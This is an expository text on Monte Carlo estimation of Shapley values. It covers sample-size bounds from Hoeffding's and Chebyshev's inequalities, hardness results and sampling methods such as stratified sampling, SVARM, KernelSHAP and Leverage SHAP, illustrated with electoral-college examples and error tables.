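Suppose we draw four orders in the three-player game and get A, B, C once, B, C, A twice and C, A, B once. A adds 12, 24, 24 and 18, an average of 19.5. The averages for B and C are 10.5 and 6. The true values for A, B and C are 18, 12 and 6. The estimates always add up to 36, because the contributions in each order do.

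Irwin Mann and Shapley used this method to study the US Electoral College in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *Values of Large Games, IV*. Queries are easy in a voting game because a program only has to add up the electoral votes in each order until it finds the pivotal state. Miller (2007), in *Voting Power in the U.S. Electoral College*, writes that the simulations gave good estimates of the states' power.

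In Miller's table of values, California had 55 of the 538 votes, or 10.2 percent, and a value of 11.0 percent. A state with three votes had 0.56 percent of the votes and a value of 0.54 percent. With 10,000 random orders, the typical error is about 0.3 percentage points for California and 0.07 for the small state. The sample would probably show that California's value is above its share of the votes, a gap of 0.8 points, but not that the small state's value is below its share, a gap of only 0.02.

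### How many orders are enough?

Liben-Nowell and colleagues note that Mann and Shapley gave no formal analysis of the error. Later authors supplied one with inequalities from probability theory. The most useful is Hoeffding's. Suppose a player's contributions all lie within a range of width r, and we average m independent draws. The probability that the average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most

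2 × exp(−2mε²/r²).

To keep this probability below some small number δ, we set the expression equal to δ and solve for m:

m = ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²).

If the contributions lie between 0 and 1, as in a voting game, r is 1. For an error below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and m is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,450 orders.

The formula doesn't contain n, so 18,000 orders are enough for ten players or ten million, just as a poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. Estimating only one player's value takes two queries per order, one just before the player arrives and one just after.

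If all n estimates must be accurate at once, the number of orders needed grows slowly with the number of players. Each estimate then has to fail with probability at most δ/n, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2n/δ). For fifty players this raises the number of orders to about 38,000. At fifty queries per order, that makes 1.9 million queries, compared with about 10¹⁵ for the exact values.

The number of orders needed is proportional to 1/ε², so reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many orders, or 1.8 million for a single player.

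Chebyshev's inequality, which is older, requires σ²/(δε²) orders, where σ is the standard deviation of the contributions and σ² is their variance. If the contributions lie between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4, so 50,000 orders are enough in the example. Maleki (2015), in *Addressing The Computational Issues of the Shapley Value*, finds that when only the range of the contributions is known, Chebyshev's inequality requires fewer orders than Hoeffding's only if we accept a failure probability above about 0.23.

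### Small values and relative error

An error of 0.01 is tolerable for California but too large for a state whose value is 0.0054, since even an estimate of zero would be within that error. For such a state we want to limit the error to a fraction of the true value, such as 10 percent. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sample size of about 6.3 million orders.

That figure is too pessimistic, because the inequality uses only the range of the contributions. A three-vote state is pivotal in about one order in 185, so its contributions are nearly always zero and their variance is small. If we treat the average of many draws as normally distributed, about 71,000 orders are enough. Castro and colleagues proposed this approach in 2009. Maleki objects that the normal distribution is exact only for an infinite sample, so the resulting error bound is not a strict guarantee.

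The problem grows with the number of players, since shares of a fixed total have to get smaller on average. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) finds that in games whose players are n datasets, the value of one dataset typically shrinks like (log n)/n as n grows. Going from ten datasets to a thousand divides that value by about 33. The estimation error has to shrink faster than the value does for the estimate to be informative.

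Liben-Nowell and colleagues found a probabilistic guarantee on every player's relative error for games that are monotone and supermodular, meaning that a player's contribution is never negative and never shrinks as the coalition grows. With m = 4n(n − 1)/ε² random orders, all n estimates are within a fraction ε of the true values with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the whole procedure several times and taking each player's median estimate raises that probability.

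The proof starts from the fact that a player in such a game adds most when arriving last, which happens in 1/n of the orders. Contributions are never negative, so the largest is at most n times the average, φ. Liben-Nowell and colleagues compared the contribution with a variable that equals nφ with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. They claimed that the contribution's variance is no larger than this variable's, which is (n − 1)φ². By Chebyshev's inequality, a player's estimate then fails with probability at most (n − 1)/(mε²), and adding this up over all n players gives at most 1/4.

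Maleki rejected the comparison because a variable varies most when it takes its two extreme values with probability 1/2 each. Liben-Nowell and colleagues accepted that a step in the proof was wrong and added a note to the paper referring readers to Maleki's thesis for a correct proof of a version of the theorem.

The disputed bound is true. Maleki's rule applies when the mean is free to vary, but here both variables have mean φ. A contribution X lies between 0 and nφ, so X² is at most nφ × X, and the average of X² is at most nφ². The variance is this average minus φ², so it is at most (n − 1)φ², and 4n(n − 1)/ε² orders are enough.

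Maleki's own proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, with the range r equal to the player's contribution on arriving last minus its contribution on arriving first. This bounds the absolute error. In a monotone supermodular game, r is at most nφ, so the same formula guarantees a relative error of at most ε with ln(2/δ) × n²/(2ε²) orders. For ten players, about 21,900 orders are enough to put all ten estimates within 10 percent with probability 3/4, compared with 36,000 from the original theorem.

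Maleki states the result for all superadditive games, in which separate coalitions never lose by merging, but it fails for some of them. In Malkevitch's $100 game, a person who arrives first or last adds nothing, so the formula gives a range of zero and a required sample size of zero, even though the second person to arrive adds $100.

The next table compares the queries that the scheme of Liben-Nowell and colleagues makes with the number that exact computation needs.

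| Players, n | Sampling, 10% error | Sampling, 1% error | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360,000 | 36 million | 1,023 |
| 20 | 3 million | 304 million | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 10.4 million | 1.04 billion | 1.07 billion |
| 50 | 49 million | 4.9 billion | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

For ten players, sampling is pointless, because going through the 36,000 orders would mean looking up the same 1,023 coalitions repeatedly. Sampling takes less computation than the exact method from 22 players up if a 10 percent error is acceptable, and from 30 players up if the error must be no more than 1 percent.

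Many games need far fewer orders. If there are twenty players and a coalition's worth is the square of its size, the variance of a player's contributions is 133, compared with the general bound of 7,600. About 2,700 orders are then enough for a 10 percent error, instead of 152,000. But the general bound can't be lowered for all games, because the unanimity game on all n players reaches it. Each player in that game adds 1 when last and nothing otherwise, so the variance is exactly (n − 1)φ².

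Supermodular games that are not monotone need an extra step. Liben-Nowell and colleagues subtract from each coalition's worth the sum of what its members would each make alone. The new game is monotone and still supermodular, so sampling gives a good relative estimate of what each player gains from cooperation, but not of the value itself. If a firm would lose 1 alone and gains 1 from cooperation, its value is zero, and a 10 percent error in the gain could put the estimate anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1.

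### Limits on any approximation

The random choices are essential. In the earlier venture of twenty firms, where only groups of more than ten earn anything, each firm's value is 1 if there are no entry fees. If some groups of ten that include firm i can also earn 1, the game is still monotone and supermodular, but i's value rises. It reaches 1.05 if all 92,378 such groups earn 1.

A deterministic method, which makes no random choices, can fail here because its queries are predictable. Someone who knows the method can give extra earnings only to groups that it skips. The method then returns the same answer whether i's value is 1 or 1.03, and no single answer is within 1 percent of both. To guarantee an error of 1 percent, such a method has to query about 55,000 of the groups. Liben-Nowell and colleagues use this argument to prove that no deterministic method achieves a relative error ε with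 a number of queries polynomial in both n and 1/ε. They left open whether polynomially many queries could be enough for a fixed error such as 1 percent, because the extra earnings can raise i's value by at most 1/n, which shrinks as the game grows.

Randomised methods have limits too. If only 18 of the 92,378 groups earn 1, firm i's value rises by about 0.001 percent. A single query has about a one in 5,000 chance of finding one of those groups, so a method needs thousands of queries to detect the rise. If the rise is ten times smaller, it needs ten times as many. By this reasoning, Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that no randomised method can keep adding digits of accuracy with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of digits. By their argument, each further digit takes at least ten times as many queries. Sampling orders takes a hundred times as many, so there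 may be room for improvement.

Both conditions on the game are necessary. With only one of them, no polynomial number of queries can distinguish a zero value from a non-zero one, as the committee of twenty and the venture with entry fees showed. A method with a relative-error guarantee would have to make that distinction, so no polynomial-time method has such a guarantee for general games.

The same obstacle exists even in weighted voting games, which have short descriptions, unless P equals NP. Sampling may still work well in typical games, and *Monte Carlo Methods for the Shapley–Shubik Power Index* lists six studies that estimate voting power this way. *A Randomized Method for the Shapley Value for the Voting Game* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2007) reports errors in experiments that were always below 20 percent and mostly below 5 percent, using a method whose running time is proportional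 to the number of voters. The method assumes that the weights follow a probability distribution, whereas the hardness proofs use weights chosen to make the problem difficult.

### Why a sample doesn't give the exact value

With twenty players, a coalition of ten others has a weight of 1/1,847,560 in a player's Shapley value, so changing that coalition's worth by 1 changes the player's value by about 0.00000054. An estimate must be within half that difference of the true value to distinguish the old value from the new one.

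Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees 95 percent confidence with about 2.5 × 10¹³ orders, if contributions lie between 0 and 1, while the exact calculation takes 1,048,575 queries. The sample is so large because it must resolve a weight of one in two million, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. In general, the weight of a middle-sized coalition is roughly 1/2ⁿ, up to a factor that grows much more slowly, so resolving it takes roughly the square of 2ⁿ orders.

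When every worth is 0 or 1, we can also try to find the exact Shapley value by rounding a close estimate. With five voters, every coalition has weight 1/5, 1/20 or 1/30, so every Shapley value is a multiple of 1/60. For example, the voter with weight 4 in the earlier game with weights 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a value of 24/60. An estimate less than 1/120 from the true value therefore rounds to it. To be 95 percent sure of getting such an estimate for one voter, we need about 26,560 orders, although the game has only 31 non-empty coalitions. With twenty players, the values are multiples of 1/232,792,560, and we need about 4 × 10¹⁷ orders.

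### Getting more from each query

We can improve on plain sampling by pairing each sampled order with its reverse. In the three-player game, averaging any order with its reverse gives the exact values. For example, A adds 12 in the order A, B, C and 24 in C, B, A, an average of 18. The same is true of any game that consists of individual earnings and bonuses for pairs, because each member of a pair arrives second, and so collects the bonus, in exactly one of the two orders. In the $100 game, the average is not exact for every pair of orders, since B collects everything in both A, B, C and C, B, A.

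Coalitions can be paired in the same way, each with the group of all players outside it. The worths of the two groups have equal weights and opposite signs in each player's value, so only their difference matters. Several methods therefore evaluate both groups.

Another improvement, called stratified sampling, is to sort a player's contributions by position in the order and sample each position separately. A always adds 12 in first place, 18 in second and 24 in third, so one draw from each position averages to exactly 18, A's Shapley value. Maleki tested stratified sampling with real data on a game of 100 electricity producers who sell their output jointly. On average, the typical error was 48 percent lower than with plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 3.7 times as many orders to match it.

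In both methods, most queries still help estimate the values of very few players. One random order takes n queries and gives one contribution per player, so with a budget of T queries the variance of an estimate is proportional to n/T. SVARM, a method by Kolpaczki and colleagues, estimates each player's average worth just after joining and just before, then subtracts the second average from the first. It uses each coalition drawn for the first average to update the estimates of all the members, and each one drawn for the second to update those of all the non-members. The variance is then at most proportional to (log n)/(T − n), provided that the spread of the worths doesn't grow with n.

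In a monotone game with 100 players and worths between 0 and 1, the variance after T queries is guaranteed to be at most 25/T for random orders and about 5/(T − 200) for SVARM. But SVARM's error depends on how much the worths vary, and they can vary far more than the players' contributions. For example, if twenty players each add 1 to any coalition, a single random order gives every value exactly. SVARM averages worths between 0 and 20, and its bound guarantees a standard deviation of 0.1 only after about 48,000 queries.

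Kolpaczki and colleagues solve this problem by averaging separately over coalitions of each size, so that each query improves the estimates of all n players. In their experiments, the stratified version clearly beat sampling by orders, while plain SVARM rarely kept up with it. A variant that never queries the same coalition twice performed about as well as KernelSHAP, the most popular method for estimating Shapley values in machine learning, on 14-player games whose exact values were known.

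KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley value by fitting. It looks for n numbers that add up to v(N) and whose sums over smaller coalitions are as close as possible to those coalitions' worths. With suitable weights on the squared errors, the best fit over all coalitions is the Shapley value. In the three-player game, the values 18, 12 and 6 give sums that exceed the worth of every single player and every pair by 6, and any other division of 36 fits worse overall. KernelSHAP queries a random sample of coalitions and solves the fitting problem using only those.

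*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* introduces Leverage SHAP, which samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. A coalition's leverage score measures how much its worth can influence the fit. For this problem, the score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, so Leverage SHAP picks a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP picks very small and very large coalitions more often than Leverage SHAP does.

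If Leverage SHAP makes on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) queries, its total squared error is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values, with probability 1 − δ. The factor γ compares how badly the best fit misses the worths with how much the players' values differ from each other. It is zero when every coalition's worth is the sum of its members' values, and 1.5 in the three-player game. The bound applies to the total error across players, so a player with a tiny value may still get a poor estimate. Chen and colleagues (2025) later proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP.

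The table shows each method's average squared error on four of the eight datasets tested, as a fraction of the sum of the squared Shapley values. Each method made ten queries per feature. The models were decision trees, for which a fast method gives the exact values. "Improved KernelSHAP" queries each coalition together with its complement and avoids repetition.

| Data | KernelSHAP | Improved KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
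|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult incomes | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES health survey | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities crime rates | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Leverage SHAP roughly halves the error of the improved KernelSHAP on average. A squared error of 0.014 still corresponds to an overall error of about 12 percent. Pairing each coalition with its complement accounts for much of the gain over plain KernelSHAP, and pairing alone reduces Leverage SHAP's squared error by a factor of about four or more.

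The newest methods use the results of earlier queries to choose which coalition to query next. *Adalina* (2026) proves that an adaptive method can reach an error ε using a number of queries proportional to n × log(4/δ)/ε², if two other quantities in its formula stay fixed. Under this guarantee, reducing the error tenfold still takes a hundred times as many queries.

Adaptive choice also takes computing time of its own. According to *ShapleyOG* (2026), Shapleig, an earlier method by Rundel and colleagues, makes much better use of each query but suits only games in which queries take so long that few are possible. The ShapleyOG method is meant to be faster. On a varied set of test games, it had a lower average error than the leading non-adaptive methods for the same total computing time when each query took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough.
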